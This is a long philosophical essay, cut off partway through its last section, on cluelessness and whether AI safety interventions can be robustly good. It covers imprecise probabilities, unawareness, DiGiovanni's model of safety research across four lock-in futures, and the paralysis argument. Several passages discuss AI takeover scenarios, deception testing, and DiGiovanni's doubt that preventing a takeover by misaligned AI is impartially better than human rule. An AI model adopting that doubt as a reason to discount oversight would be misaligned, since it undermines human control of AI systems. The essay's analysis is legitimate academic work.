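# Is any AI intervention robustly good when its long-run effects are unknown?

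## What it takes for an AI intervention to be robustly good

People who work on the risks of artificial intelligence often look for interventions that are *robustly good*, meaning worth carrying out on every reasonable forecast of how AI will develop and on every serious moral view. A government or donor could carry out such an intervention without first settling which forecast or moral view is correct. Philosophical work on *cluelessness* casts doubt on whether any such intervention exists. It concerns the effects an act has over centuries, which in total probably matter more than its foreseeable effects. If nobody can tell whether those long-run effects are good or bad on balance, we need an argument for calling an act good overall, and a stronger argument for calling it robustly good.

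Suppose a foundation is deciding whether to spend a million dollars on a technical AI safety project, such as research into detecting when an AI system deceives its testers. If the foundation declines, the money stays in its endowment. Declining is the *default*, the course that people would follow if nobody carried out the intervention. The project is meant to help developers catch a dangerous system before they release it, but a company with a better test for deception might also feel safe releasing a system that it would otherwise have held back. The project's *sign* is whether its total effect is better or worse than the default. Calling the project robustly good means claiming that its sign is positive under every reasonable set of starting assumptions.

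### The robustness screen

No single source fixes what "robustly good" means, so any exact definition is a reconstruction of how people use the words. A natural one has two ingredients. Let M be the set of moral views that deserve a hearing, and P the set of probability functions that do, where a probability function gives the chance of each possible outcome under each option. Option A then passes the *robustness screen* against the default D only if

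EV(A) > EV(D) for every moral view in M and every probability function in P.

The expected value (EV) of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The values come from the moral view and the probabilities from the probability function, so each pairing of the two gives its own comparison between A and D. Some moral views do not rank options by expected value. A view built on rights, for example, may forbid certain acts and leave people free to choose among the rest. For such a view, the condition is that the view permits A.

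An option can pass the screen without having a good result in every possible future. A vaccine can pass even though a few patients react badly to it, provided that the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm on every pairing. The screen is still very demanding, because adding a moral view to M or a probability function to P can never help an option pass and may make it fail. If P includes even one probability function on which the safety project is certain to backfire, the project fails. The result therefore depends heavily on which moral views and probability functions count as admissible, and people who disagree about whether the project is robustly good may really be disagreeing about that.

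### Imprecise probabilities and the maximality rule

On the orthodox Bayesian account of rational belief, a person has one probability function, so P would need only one member. Andreas Mogensen (2019) objects in *Maximal cluelessness* that evidence about an act's remote effects is often too thin or equivocal to support any exact probability. In such a case, a person has no grounds for picking 0.41 over 0.37. The alternative is to represent the person's beliefs with a set of probability functions, the *representor*, which contains every function the evidence does not rule out. Isaac Levi and Peter Walley championed models of this kind. According to Chandler, the main argument for them is that they capture suspension of judgment better than a single number can.

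Suppose the safety project either helps, making the future 100 units better than the default, or backfires, making it 60 units worse. The foundation's representor contains two probability functions.

| Probability function | Chance that the project helps | Expected value of funding, relative to the default |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 60 = +20 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 60 = −12 |

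The break-even chance is 0.375, and the foundation has two functions that give chances on either side of it. If it had only the first, it should pay, but if it had only the second, it should keep its money.

What to do then depends on a further rule. Mogensen finds the *maximality rule* plausible, on which one option is better than another only if its expected value is higher on every function in the representor. He likewise counts two options as equally good only if their expected values match on every function. Funding and declining meet neither condition. They are *incomparable*, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good, and the rule permits both.

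Incomparable options differ from equal ones in how a small bonus affects them. If two options were exactly equal, adding one unit of value to either would make it better. Adding one unit to funding in the example changes the figures to +21 and −11, so the options remain incomparable. It also doesn't matter how many functions are on each side. Funding and declining would still be incomparable if the representor had a thousand functions at +20 and one at −0.1. If the second function in the example had assigned success a probability of 0.4, its figure would have been +4, and funding would have been better because both figures would be positive.

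Mogensen concedes that once there are three options, the maximality rule can, oddly, permit one that is not the best on any function. Suppose one option is worth 10 on the first function and 0 on the second, another is worth 0 and 10, and a third is worth 4 on both. The rule permits the third because neither of the others beats it on both functions. He accepts this because the rule never prefers one option to another when the functions rank them differently.

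To pass the robustness screen, an intervention must be good under every moral view considered, as well as under every set of probabilities. The foundation's project fails this test on the numbers above. That does not make the project bad, since declining to fund it would also fail.

### Simple and complex cluelessness

The invented figures don't explain why anyone's representor should straddle zero in real cases. The modern debate about this began with James Lenman's paper *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000). Lenman criticized consequentialism, the family of moral theories that judge acts by their consequences alone. Consequentialists must count all of an act's consequences, which continue for as long as history does. Mogensen illustrates the problem with a story told by the priest Max Tremmel about Johann Kühberger, his predecessor as director of music at the cathedral in Passau.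 Kühberger had said that, as a boy, he saved the young Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube.

An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum that shares Lenman's title, *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, sets out his argument in three premises: we have no idea what the long-term effects of our acts will be; so we have no idea what reasons consequentialism gives us; but an adequate ethical theory must guide us. The essay casts doubt on all three, arguing among other things that the question of what matters comes before the question of whether anyone can keep track of it. That may defend consequentialism as a theory, but it does little to help a foundation decide what to fund. Giving up consequentialism wouldn't solve the foundation's problem either, because, as the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves points out in *Cluelessness* (2016), any plausible moral theory gives consequences some weight.

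Greaves also rejects the reassuring idea, suggested by G. E. Moore and asserted by J. J. C. Smart, that the effects of an act die away like ripples on a pond. She gives the example of someone who stops to help an old lady across the road. The delay changes by a few seconds when other people reach other places, which changes whom they meet and, for some of them, which child they conceive. Everything that child does, and all that follows from it, then traces back to the crossing. These effects spread through later generations and do not fade.

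Greaves uses the mathematics of random walks to reject the other reassuring thought, that so many good and bad effects must cancel out. If each effect is a step of fixed size, equally likely to go up or down and independent of the others, the expected distance from the starting point after n steps is proportional to the square root of n. A hundred times as many effects therefore make the typical imbalance ten times as large. She concludes that nobody can be much more than 50% confident that helping the old lady will turn out better than walking on.

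However, she denies that this should trouble anyone who chooses by expected value. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to an additional murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, there is an equally plausible one in which walking on does. If both stories have probability q and the dictator's rule has value −V, then relative to walking on, helping loses qV in expectation through the first story and gains qV through the second. These cancel, so the comparison depends only on the foreseeable benefit to the old lady. This is an example of *simple cluelessness*, in which a person doesn't know the long-run effects but has no reason to think they favour one option over the other, and so may treat them as cancelling in expectation.

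The step from "no reason to favour either story" to "equal probabilities" relies on a principle of indifference, which Lenman rejects with some reason. Someone who knows only that a book's cover is a single colour might reason that it is either red or not red, and so give red a probability of one half, but could also list n possible colours and give red a probability of 1/n. An unrestricted principle of indifference permits both answers, which contradict each other. Greaves replies that this paradox refutes only the unrestricted version. She notes that medical statistics ordinarily starts from a "flat" prior, which is an application of indifference, and that people rely on it when they follow their doctor's advice about test results. Mason (2004), in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference*, reaches a similar conclusion on the grounds that the principle has no independent defence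 but practical reasoning of every kind would collapse without it. The matched stories about the dictator do seem as strong a case for indifference as any. However, Yim argues in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* that Greaves's way of separating the harmless cases from the serious ones fails.

Greaves thinks the serious cases are those of *complex cluelessness*, in which there are systematic reasons to expect one option's long-run effects to be substantially better than another's, other systematic reasons to expect them to be substantially worse, and no evident way to weigh the two. Her example is a donation to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes insecticide-treated bednets. Charity evaluators rank it highly because it saves young children's lives. But a child who survives adds one person to the population for perhaps sixty years and may have children in turn, while lower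 child mortality also changes how many children parents choose to have. It is hard to estimate the net effect on population, and harder still to judge whether a larger population is good. Greaves also raises Emily Clough's worry that clinics funded from abroad weaken the pressure on governments to provide health care themselves.

These considerations are not symmetric. The cases for thinking the world overpopulated and underpopulated rest on different arguments and evidence, so we can't give each a probability of one half just because both are inconclusive. The foundation's AI project raises the same problem. A deception test might stop a dangerous release or encourage one, but these possibilities depend on different facts about how companies behave, and nothing guarantees that they balance.

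Mogensen argues that, given the maximality rule and a representor wide enough to reflect real ignorance of indirect effects, a donor who cares only about doing the most good need not prefer paying for bednets to paying for Make-A-Wish, or the reverse. Make-A-Wish, an American charity, spends about $7,500 on average to grant a wish to a critically ill child. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2018 that saving a young child's life through bednets cost about $4,500.

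An orthodox Bayesian can reject the first step. On this view, which Greaves allows may be right, each person settles on her own probabilities, by whatever means, and acts on them. P then shrinks to a single function for each person, and complex cluelessness becomes ordinary uncertainty accompanied by an unpleasant feeling. Mogensen calls the appeal to expected value naive, for the reason already given about evidence and exact numbers. Neither claims to have refuted the orthodox position, and for a reader who holds it, interventions will pass the robustness screen much more easily.

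Greaves is also unsure that the maximality rule describes the predicament correctly. If it permits both funding and declining, the donor is in the position of Buridan's ass, the donkey that starved between two equally good options, and most people in that position would pick one without distress. A stricter rule, which permits an option only if no alternative beats it on any function in the representor, would forbid both. She finds a third account more promising. It holds that it is indeterminate whether either option is permissible, which explains why the choice feels so uncomfortable. But she ends by questioning the whole diagnosis, because choosing a career, having a child and going to war all involve weighty reasons on both sides with no agreed way to weigh them, and most people make these decisions without concluding that they have no clue. Either donors who feel paralysed are making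 too much of a common difficulty, or the conditions for complex cluelessness miss what is special about their case.

### Possibilities nobody has thought of

The discussion so far has assumed that the person choosing has the relevant considerations in view. *Unawareness* means not having thought of some relevant possibilities, or having only a coarse idea of them. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, a philosophical study of the subject, Steele and Stefánsson count a person as aware of a possibility if she could factor it into the decision at hand without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. Their main example is a conservationist who wants to get rid of prickly pear, an invasive cactus. She can release a moth that may eat it or keep uprooting it by hand, and she considers only whether the moth will eat the cactus. She does not think of the possibility that it might eat native plants and become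 a pest itself. The example is based on events in Australia in the 1920s, where the moth ate the cactus and the outcome was good, though other imported species turned out worse. Steele and Stefánsson also describe Iceland's first hydropower plant, built in 1904. The people who chose it over imported coal may well have chosen rightly, but they were unaware of one of the best reasons for doing so, the effect of coal on the climate.

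A person can face unawareness without complex cluelessness, or complex cluelessness without unawareness. The conservationist might have excellent evidence that the moth eats prickly pear nine times in ten, and so have no trouble weighing the considerations on her list, even though the list omits the most important one. Someone else might have a complete list but not know how to weigh what is on it. In practice, unawareness probably contributes to complex cluelessness, since a person who suspects that her list is incomplete has one more reason to distrust her weighing. But someone can accept that she has overlooked a lot and still think a best guess is good enough to act on.

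Unawareness raises a difficulty for the robustness screen that widening the set of probabilities does not obviously solve. Expected value is a sum over outcomes, so it leaves out any outcome that nobody has thought of. Other outcomes may appear only under a heading such as "an AI system escapes human control", which covers futures of very different worth, and the moral view does not by itself determine what value to assign to it. Adding a term for "everything else" gives the missing outcomes a place in the calculation without giving them a value. Steele and Stefánsson are more hopeful. They argue that although nobody can foresee what she will become aware of, people learn to recognise the situations in which their awareness is likely to grow, and can plan for that without abandoning the Bayesian framework. However, the foundation needs to know whether the surprises will favour the safety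 project, and it cannot learn this just from knowing that surprises are coming.

### The rival answers

On the most pessimistic view, no AI intervention is robustly good, because unawareness leaves the expected difference between any intervention and the default so imprecise that it ranges from negative to positive. The paralysis argument is separate and starts from the *constraint against harming*, the principle that reasons not to do harm outweigh reasons to confer equal benefits or prevent equal harms. Almost anything a person does will lead by some route to serious harm for somebody, so the argument concludes that the constraint forbids most action, including most action on AI. Others think some AI interventions are robustly good. Many of them point to *lock-in*, an event after which the values or institutions that govern the long-run future become very hard to change. If such an event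 is near, a donor may be able to influence the distant future by influencing that event.

Others would change the test. *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, disputes that maximality is the only or the most plausible rule for someone with imprecise probabilities. It explores whether a representor can support one option more strongly than another without unanimity. Under such a standard, there could be reason enough to fund the safety project if a thousand probability functions favoured it and one was narrowly against it.

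## The case that no intervention passes

### From two charities to every choice

Mogensen's comparison of two charities illustrates the pessimistic view. Make-A-Wish let Miles Scott, a boy who had completed treatment for leukaemia, spend a day as Batman's sidekick in San Francisco. The day cost the city about $105,000, which two donors covered. The philosopher Peter Singer, a leading voice in effective altruism, the movement to do the most good with one's money and time, questioned such spending because saving a life is better than making a wish come true. Mogensen replies that this is true only if all else is equal, and that saving the life would be worse if its indirect effects were bad enough.

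For bednets, those effects include the changes in population that Greaves described. Mogensen adds that larger populations put more strain on the natural world but have also coincided with faster invention, and that these changes presumably alter the risk of human extinction slightly. According to Mogensen, so much depends on humanity's survival that a shift of a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point in that risk could outweigh everything else in the comparison. A donor who doesn't know whether bednets raise or lower the risk therefore can't say that they do more good than granting wishes.

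This conclusion holds only if the donor's representor contains a probability function that favours Make-A-Wish, and Mogensen admits that he cannot prove it does. Philosophers have no accepted theory of how imprecise probabilities should follow from evidence. Roger White proposed that a person's range of probabilities should cover every objective chance that her evidence leaves open. James Joyce gave a counterexample in which a coin is drawn at random from an urn where, for every coin biased towards heads, there is another equally biased towards tails. The coin could have any bias, yet the right probability for heads is exactly one half. So total ignorance of a mechanism can justify an exact probability if the ignorance is symmetrical. Mogensen relies largely on intuition, though he thinks enough people share it that the burden of proof falls on those who deny it.

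Mogensen extends his doubts to work on preventing extinction, including work on the dangers of AI. Nobody has good evidence that such work achieves its ultimate aim, because nobody can observe its effects over thousands of years. People rely instead on conjecture, which has a poor record where researchers have been able to check it. He expects that the maximality rule won't require an impartial donor to support this work, but he says the question needs further study. He is inclined to believe that effective altruists' usual rankings are correct, but he knows of no decision theory that supports them without neglecting the long term or understating how little anyone knows.

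In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Andreas Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness*, one reader asked why doubts about bednets should bear on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI risk. The reader argued that how uncertain a decision is depends on the facts of that decision. This is a fair objection to anyone who generalizes from two charities to all acts. A general conclusion needs a source of ignorance that affects every choice, and unawareness is a plausible candidate.

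### Three premises

Anthony DiGiovanni (2025) bases the general argument on unawareness in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, the third of four posts on the Forum. He restated it in June 2026 in a summary, *Cluelessness*, which has the same main title as Greaves's paper. The Forum's organisers then held a competition for critiques and invited readers to question him in an "ask me anything" session (*AMA*).

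DiGiovanni's argument is about *impartial* preferences. A person has one if she prefers act A to act B because of how their consequences compare when everyone affected counts, however distant in space or time. The argument has three premises, one normative, one conceptual and one empirical.

Under the normative premise, a person is justified in preferring act A to another act on impartial grounds only if she can argue that A has the higher expected value in a broad sense, meaning that an idealised version of herself, able to add up every possible consequence of both acts, would rank A higher. She need not do the sum herself, but if she relies on a rule such as "prevent disasters", she needs a reason to think that the rule tends to favour the same acts as the full sum would. DiGiovanni concedes that it is unclear what it means to have expectations about an idealised self, and says that he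 feels relatively confused about this premise.

Some critics reply that people have to choose something, so no two options can be incomparable. DiGiovanni answers that having to choose does not give people an impartial reason to choose either option. This seems right. A driver at an unmarked fork has to take one of the roads, but that is not evidence about which one leads home.

According to the conceptual premise, if a person's understanding of the possible consequences is coarse enough, she has no argument that her idealised self would rank act A above, below or level with act B, so the two acts are incomparable for her. DiGiovanni uses this premise to reject both exact expected values and the fallback of making a best guess about which act is better without putting a number on it. He objects that such judgments are arbitrary, not that they are hard to make. A hunch about the answer can't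 settle the comparison either, because it is one more piece of evidence to weigh against the rest. People who defend precise estimates reject this premise.

The empirical premise is that unawareness leaves our understanding of any two acts at least that coarse. People overlook things in everyday decisions too, so the argument might seem to rule out everyday comparisons as well. DiGiovanni answers that a comparison fails when its result depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the missing details. A commuter choosing the quicker of two routes has not imagined every mishap, but she knows how traffic works and has driven both roads many times, so filling in the details differently rarely changes her answer. If she asked which route would be better for everyone who will ever live, she would have neither kind of knowledge. On this account, we can easily judge an act by a local goal even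 when we can't judge it by an impartial one.

DiGiovanni concludes from these premises that nobody is justified in impartially preferring any act to any other. The conclusion follows, but it requires the empirical premise to hold for every pair of acts, so a single pair that someone understood well enough would be a counterexample. In an August 2026 comment, he said only that people are "probably" clueless about every pair at present. He added that much more evidence and better concepts might one day allow some comparisons, though he expects both to be very hard to get.

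### Expected value with possibilities missing

To apply the argument to a particular project, DiGiovanni needs a version of expected value that includes outcomes nobody has thought of. He calls it *unawareness-inclusive expected value*. It starts with a list of hypotheses that a person is aware of, such as "a misaligned superintelligence takes over" (an AI system far more capable than people, with goals that conflict with theirs). It then adds a *catch-all hypothesis*, which covers every possible world that the list leaves out.

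Each hypothesis covers worlds of very different value, so the person describes some specific versions of it and gives each a value. After a takeover, the AI might turn everything within reach into paperclips, or it might leave humans 1% of the reachable universe. Her evidence does not settle how likely these versions are. In DiGiovanni's example, one probability function gives the paperclip version a weight of 0.8 and the human share 0.2, while another reverses the weights. If the paperclip version were worth 0 and the other version 10, a takeover would have an expected value of 2 on the first function and 8 on the second.

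Let P be the set of admissible probability functions, w any specific version of any hypothesis, and v(w) its value. The unawareness-inclusive expected value (UEV) of act A is then a set of numbers, one for each function:

UEV(A) = { Σ p(w | A) × v(w) : p in P }

Here p(w | A) is the probability of w if the person does A, and the sum runs over all the specific versions. DiGiovanni then compares acts as in the maximality rule. The spread can remain even when a person has an exact probability for every hypothesis. For example, someone could be sure that the chance of a takeover is exactly 10% and still have no idea how bad the takeover would be.

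Two acts can be comparable even when the value of each varies widely from one function to another. Suppose A is worth 2 on one function and 8 on another, while B is worth 1 and 7. The two ranges mostly overlap, but A is better by one unit on both functions. DiGiovanni's conclusion follows only if one act is better than the other on some functions and worse on others, so he has to argue that unawareness affects the two acts unequally.

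### Why the spread is so wide

One of DiGiovanni's arguments concerns the catch-all, the considerations we haven't thought of yet. Someone who campaigns for the welfare of AI systems that might have experiences may discover a new worry, that public sympathy for AI systems could make it easier for misaligned ones to take power. She then has to decide whether this discovery should make her more pessimistic about the considerations she hasn't discovered. To answer as a Bayesian, she would need to know how likely she was to notice such a worry if those considerations were mostly bad, and how likely if they were mostly good. DiGiovanni sees no principled way to estimate these probabilities. For similar reasons, he denies that she may assume the undiscovered effects cancel out.

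Her list is also likely to be a biased sample of the relevant hypotheses. People who like to act tend to think of reasons why acting will help, and timid people tend to think of dangers. Her list also depends on her interests, what she happens to read and which ideas the founders of her intellectual community had first. She can't correct for this bias as a pollster with a known skew could, because when she thinks about the far future she doesn't know which way her list is skewed, or by how much. Even if most of the considerations on it favour a project, the full set might favour the project less, or more, or might count against it.

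The argument from bias supports caution about any confident estimate of an intervention's total value. It doesn't show how wide the range of estimates should be, and a bias of unknown direction might be too weak to reverse a strong case. DiGiovanni answers that impartial value is unusually sensitive to missing considerations, because one of them could change the value of the whole future. The argument therefore depends on this claim about sensitivity, which has to be supported by examples of considerations that reversed earlier judgments.

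The other argument addresses people who hope to avoid a catch-all by dividing the future into categories that cover every possibility. For the welfare campaign, the categories might depend on how hard it is to detect experience in an AI system, how sympathetic the public is by default and how cooperative AI systems tend to be. Ten such features with two possible values each yield 1,024 categories, and twenty yield more than a million. Nobody can assess that many, so people use a handful of features and the categories stay broad.

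DiGiovanni asks readers to try assessing one category. Suppose experience is hard to detect, most people want AI systems under heavy control but would change their minds if they saw the systems as persons, and misaligned systems cooperate more with those who treat them well. The campaign might prevent great cruelty and encourage cooperation, or it might weaken safeguards that people turn out to need. The description does not determine which effect is larger. To assess the category, a person has to imagine more specific scenarios within it. She will miss some of those too, so she needs a smaller catch-all inside each category for the ones she misses.

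### Choosing the right target and hitting it

DiGiovanni, who credits the framework to Anni Leskelä, names two conditions an AI project must meet to be good overall. It has *outcome robustness* if the change it aims at would be good. It has *implementation robustness* if it brings about that change without causing harm that outweighs it.

The foundation's deception test is meant to lower the risk that AI systems take power from humanity. DiGiovanni doubts that anyone can be sure this is an improvement from an impartial standpoint, though most people would assume it is. His reason is that the alternative to an AI takeover is a future run by humans. Some human motives are frightening, and humans might reflect less carefully than AI systems before fixing their values for good. He also considers stranger possibilities, such as encounters with alien civilisations.

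Even if reducing that risk is good, the test might not reduce it. A company that owns a reliable test could grow complacent, and the researchers who build it might otherwise have done something more useful. The test might also work as intended but do more harm than good through its side effects, for instance by intensifying a race between states that ends in a war with new weapons. Someone who has established that an AI takeover would be terrible can easily forget to check whether a given project makes one less likely.

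DiGiovanni notes that a project with side effects would still be good if those effects were beneficial on balance, or if its main benefit clearly outweighed them. He denies that anyone has grounds for claiming either about AI safety work.

### One safety project and four futures

DiGiovanni illustrates the argument with a model of technical safety research. He supposes that the future will soon settle into one of four lasting states. This is a concession to people who see lock-in as a way to influence the distant future, because it lets him ignore all the research's effects except those on the probabilities of the four states. His stipulation that the rogue AI future is worth between 0 and 1 sets the unit of value in the table.

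| Future | What happens | Change in probability due to the research | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI | AI systems that have disempowered humanity lock in their values and colonise space | −0.02 to +0.01 | 0 to 1 |
| Benevolent humans | Relatively benevolent humans lock in their values and colonise space | −0.005 to +0.01 | 0.2 to 2 |
| Malevolent humans | Relatively malevolent humans lock in their values and colonise space | Whatever makes the four changes sum to zero | −0.5 to 0.1 |
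| Other | Everything else, including futures in which nobody from Earth colonises space | −0.021 to +0.026 | −0.2 to 1.5 |

The net effect of the research is the sum, over all four futures, of the change in each future's probability times that future's value. Because the changes in probability sum to zero, the net effect depends on the differences between the values, not on their absolute levels.

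DiGiovanni then picks pairs of cases from within these ranges. In one pair the research lowers the probability of rogue AI by 0.02. Of that, 0.01 goes to benevolent humans, 0.009 to other futures and 0.001 to malevolent humans. Rogue AI is worth 0.7, malevolent humans −0.2 and other futures 0. If the benevolent future is worth 2, the net effect is

(−0.02 × 0.7) + (0.01 × 2) + (0.001 × −0.2) + (0.009 × 0) = +0.0058.

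If the benevolent future is worth only 0.2 and nothing else changes, the second term falls from 0.02 to 0.002 and the total becomes −0.0122.

He presents this pair as a test of whether benevolent humans are better than rogue AI, but the result also depends on where the probability taken from rogue AI goes. Only half of it goes to benevolent humans, and the rest goes to futures worth less than rogue AI. For the research to break even, the benevolent future must therefore be worth 1.42, about twice as much as rogue AI. At a value of 1, that future would be clearly better than rogue AI, but the research would still come out at −0.0042.

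Another pair differs on whether the research reduces the risk of rogue AI at all. Rogue AI is now worth 0, so its term is zero in both sums. Benevolent humans are worth 0.6, malevolent humans −0.1 and other futures 0.5. The research raises the probability of benevolent humans by 0.01 and of malevolent humans by 0.005. If it lowers the probability of rogue AI by 0.005 and of other futures by 0.01, the net effect is 0.006 − 0.0005 − 0.005 = +0.0005. If it instead raises the probability of rogue AI by 0.005, the probability of other futures has to fall by 0.02, and the net effect is 0.006 − 0.0005 − 0.01 = −0.0045. The second result is lower only because an additional 0.01 of probability is taken from other futures.

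In both remaining cases, the research lowers the probability of rogue AI by 0.002. If all of that probability goes to benevolent humans, the net effect is +0.0010. If four-fifths of it goes to other futures that are worse than rogue AI, the net effect is about −0.0003.

These are single cases, and the full ranges allow much larger effects. The net effect ranges from about −0.085 when every quantity is set to the most harmful end of its range to about +0.092 when every quantity is set to the most beneficial end, and both extremes use the same four values.

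| Future | Value in both extremes | Change in probability, worst case | Change in probability, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI | 1 | −0.02 | +0.01 |
| Benevolent humans | 2 | −0.005 | +0.01 |
| Malevolent humans | −0.5 | +0.046 | −0.046 |
| Other | 1.5 | −0.021 | +0.026 |
| Net effect | | −0.0845 | +0.0920 |

Strangely, the research makes rogue AI more likely in the best case and reduces its probability by the full 0.02 in the worst case. This happens because rule by malevolent humans is the worst of the four futures, and the change in its probability has to offset the changes in the other three. That probability can move by 0.046 in either direction, more than twice the largest change DiGiovanni allows for rogue AI. He never argues that safety research has so large an effect on which humans end up in charge. If the probability of malevolent humans stays fixed, the range shrinks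 to well under half its width, between −0.035 and about +0.037, but still crosses zero.

### What invented numbers can establish

DiGiovanni calls these inputs "wild guesses" and says he made them up to make a point, so they are not evidence that the real figures straddle zero. Anyone can make a project pass or fail by choosing narrow or wide enough ranges. He does show that if our ignorance is anything like these ranges, and we follow the maximality rule, we can't say that the research is better than nothing. He also challenges his critics to justify narrower ranges.

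A critic could take the midpoint of every range, get a net effect of about +0.0019, and fund the research. DiGiovanni thinks this replaces an honest range with an arbitrary number. But the ends of his ranges are arbitrary too, and a small change to them can determine whether a project passes. He concedes that the model is only the least bad way to represent a vague state of mind with numbers. If so, it only weakly supports any verdict that depends on exactly where a range ends.

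The model's assumption that the values vary independently is more questionable. It allows a high value for rogue AI to go with a low value for benevolent humans. If the research only moves 0.01 of probability from rogue AI to benevolent humans, its net effect is 0.01 times the difference between their values, which the ranges allow to lie anywhere from −0.008 to +0.02. But a person's uncertainty about the two futures may have common causes. If she came to think that space colonies contain few conscious beings whoever builds them, she would lower both values. Every function in her representor could rank benevolent humans above rogue AI even though the two ranges overlap, just as A beat B in the earlier example, and the research would then be good on every function.

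However, this only helps with outcome robustness. In the last of DiGiovanni's pairs, benevolent humans were better than rogue AI and the research reduced the risk of rogue AI, but the net effect still changed sign depending on which futures gained the probability that rogue AI lost. So a defender of the research also needs to argue that the futures it makes more likely are better, on average, than the ones it makes less likely. The maximality rule requires that argument to hold for every admissible function, so DiGiovanni needs only one for which it fails. Someone who prefers a weaker rule can accept all his ranges and still reject his verdict.

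Suppose a company disbands the team doing the research, exactly undoing its effects. Every sign in the model flips, so the net effect lies between about −0.092 and +0.085, and impartial considerations provide no objection to disbanding the team. Many people will find this absurd and conclude that a premise must be false. DiGiovanni replies that nobody can intuit which of two acts has the better total consequences, because there are far too many effects to add up. That is a reasonable answer to intuitions about totals. But Mogensen also relied on intuition to claim that our evidence permits both probability functions that make the net effect positive and ones that make it negative, so neither side can dismiss the other's intuitions just for being intuitions.

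### What passing would be worth

DiGiovanni points out that even if some project did pass, this would matter less than people expect. Suppose the default is worth 0 on each of two probability functions. Project A is worth +1 on both, so it beats the default and passes. Project B is worth +10 on one function and −5 on the other, so it fails. Since B is better than A on one function and worse on the other, the two projects are incomparable. An impartial funder therefore knows that A is better than doing nothing, but has no reason to choose A over B.

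Whether a project passes can also depend on how other people respond. Suppose another donor, Bob, will carry out B if the foundation does nothing, but will drop it if the foundation funds A. Funding A now gains 1 and loses 10 on the first function, a net effect of −9. On the second function it gains 1 and avoids a loss of 5, a net effect of +6. Project A no longer passes, even though its own effects have not changed, because it displaces a project that failed the test. Such displacement is probably common in AI safety, where grants draw a limited number of researchers from one project to another.

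The same figures also weaken the case for studying the problem first. Suppose the foundation would eventually choose B without further thought, but would choose A after years of study. Because A and B are incomparable, the expected result of the study gives the foundation no impartial reason to do it. DiGiovanni calls this picture oversimplified and allows that some other principle might justify the study.

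### What the conclusion leaves standing

In DiGiovanni's view, doing nothing also has unknown total consequences, so impartial altruism favors neither inaction nor safety research. He does not claim that the research does harm or that inaction is safer. He also does not conclude that nothing matters, because rules such as not deceiving people, and virtues such as compassion, can still guide someone when impartial values cannot. For example, a foundation that had promised its donors to support AI research would have a reason to fund it that does not depend on how the next million years turn out.

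This still keeps every project from passing the robustness screen, because a view that counts all consequences impartially is surely among the serious moral views. If DiGiovanni is right, no project beats the default on that view, whatever the other views imply.

DiGiovanni thinks a critic's priorities should depend on which premise she rejects. If she rejects the normative premise because she thinks she may leave out consequences she is clueless about, she should arguably prioritize helping people in the near term. If she rejects the conceptual premise and trusts best guesses about the whole future, she should weigh as many strange considerations as she can, since they count by her own standard. Other people will keep working on AI risk because nobody has offered them anything better. DiGiovanni asks them to admit that this is their reason, and expects those who do to be more open to a better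 option if one comes along.

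## The case that constraints on harming forbid most action

Someone who accepts DiGiovanni's conclusion might fall back on ordinary moral rules, such as the rule against harming people, which seem not to require forecasts of the far future. In *The paralysis argument*, the philosophers MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) contend that distant effects cause more trouble for this rule than for impartial altruism. They argue that the usual constraint against harming would require people to do as little as possible, whereas an impartial altruist who has no clue which act is better has no impartial reason to prefer inaction.

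Mogensen and MacAskill mean this as a *reductio*, an argument that discredits its premises by showing that they lead to an absurd conclusion. They mention the Jain ideal of sitting motionless until one starves, to avoid harming any living thing, but they don't recommend it. They later published the argument under the same title in the journal *Philosophers' Imprint* (2021).

### Two asymmetries and a pair of dice

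The constraint combines two principles. According to the *doctrine of doing and allowing*, reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons against letting an equal harm happen. According to the *harm-benefit asymmetry*, reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons to provide an equal benefit.

People who believe in constraints need to compare doing harm with doing good, as well as with letting harm happen. A case from the philosopher Philippa Foot shows why. You are driving to rescue five people from the incoming tide, and you can reach them in time only by running over someone on a narrow path. Most people think you must stop. The claim that killing is worse than letting die isn't enough to explain why, because by driving on you would also actively save five people.

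MacAskill and Mogensen assume that the asymmetry between doing and allowing harm has no counterpart for benefits. Suppose you have the only vial of a drug and can either use it to save one person or let someone else use it to save five. You should obviously let the other person have it. But if saving people yourself took priority over letting others save them, as not killing takes priority over not letting die, you would have to use the vial to save the one.

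MacAskill and Mogensen rely on the factual premise that a few seconds' delay can change who is born, which Greaves illustrated with the old lady crossing the road. They imagine driving to the supermarket to buy milk. The average American motorist has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and about three accidents in a thousand are fatal, so roughly one motorist in a hundred will be in a fatal crash. Once the trip has changed the identities of enough future motorists, some people will die in crashes that would not otherwise have happened, and others will escape crashes that would have killed them. We have no reason to expect the trip to cause more of these deaths than it prevents, or the reverse.

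MacAskill and Mogensen compare a trip to buy milk to shaking a sealed box that contains the enchanted Dice of Fortuna. You don't know how many sides the dice have. A roll below the average saves a life, and a roll of the average or above kills someone. You get a dollar for shaking the box. They think it clear that a believer in constraints should leave the box alone, since neither the chance of saving a life nor the dollar makes up for the chance of killing. They think the trip is the same gamble on a larger scale.

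### What the weights do

MacAskill and Mogensen apply the constraint under uncertainty using a method from the philosopher Seth Lazar. The method ranks outcomes by how strongly moral reasons favour them, so an outcome in which you killed someone ranks below one in which you let the same person die. It then averages over the outcomes, weighting each by its probability.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the drive is expected to cause 1,000 indirect harms and 1,000 indirect benefits of equal size, and that the milk is worth 50 on the same scale. Suppose also that harms count double when a person does them and once when she allows them.

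| | Driving to the supermarket | Staying still |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect harms | 2 × −1,000 = −2,000 | −1,000 |
| Indirect benefits | +1,000 | +1,000 |
| Direct benefit | +50 | 0 |
| Total | −950 | 0 |

The indirect effects of driving leave −1,000, and the milk barely reduces that.

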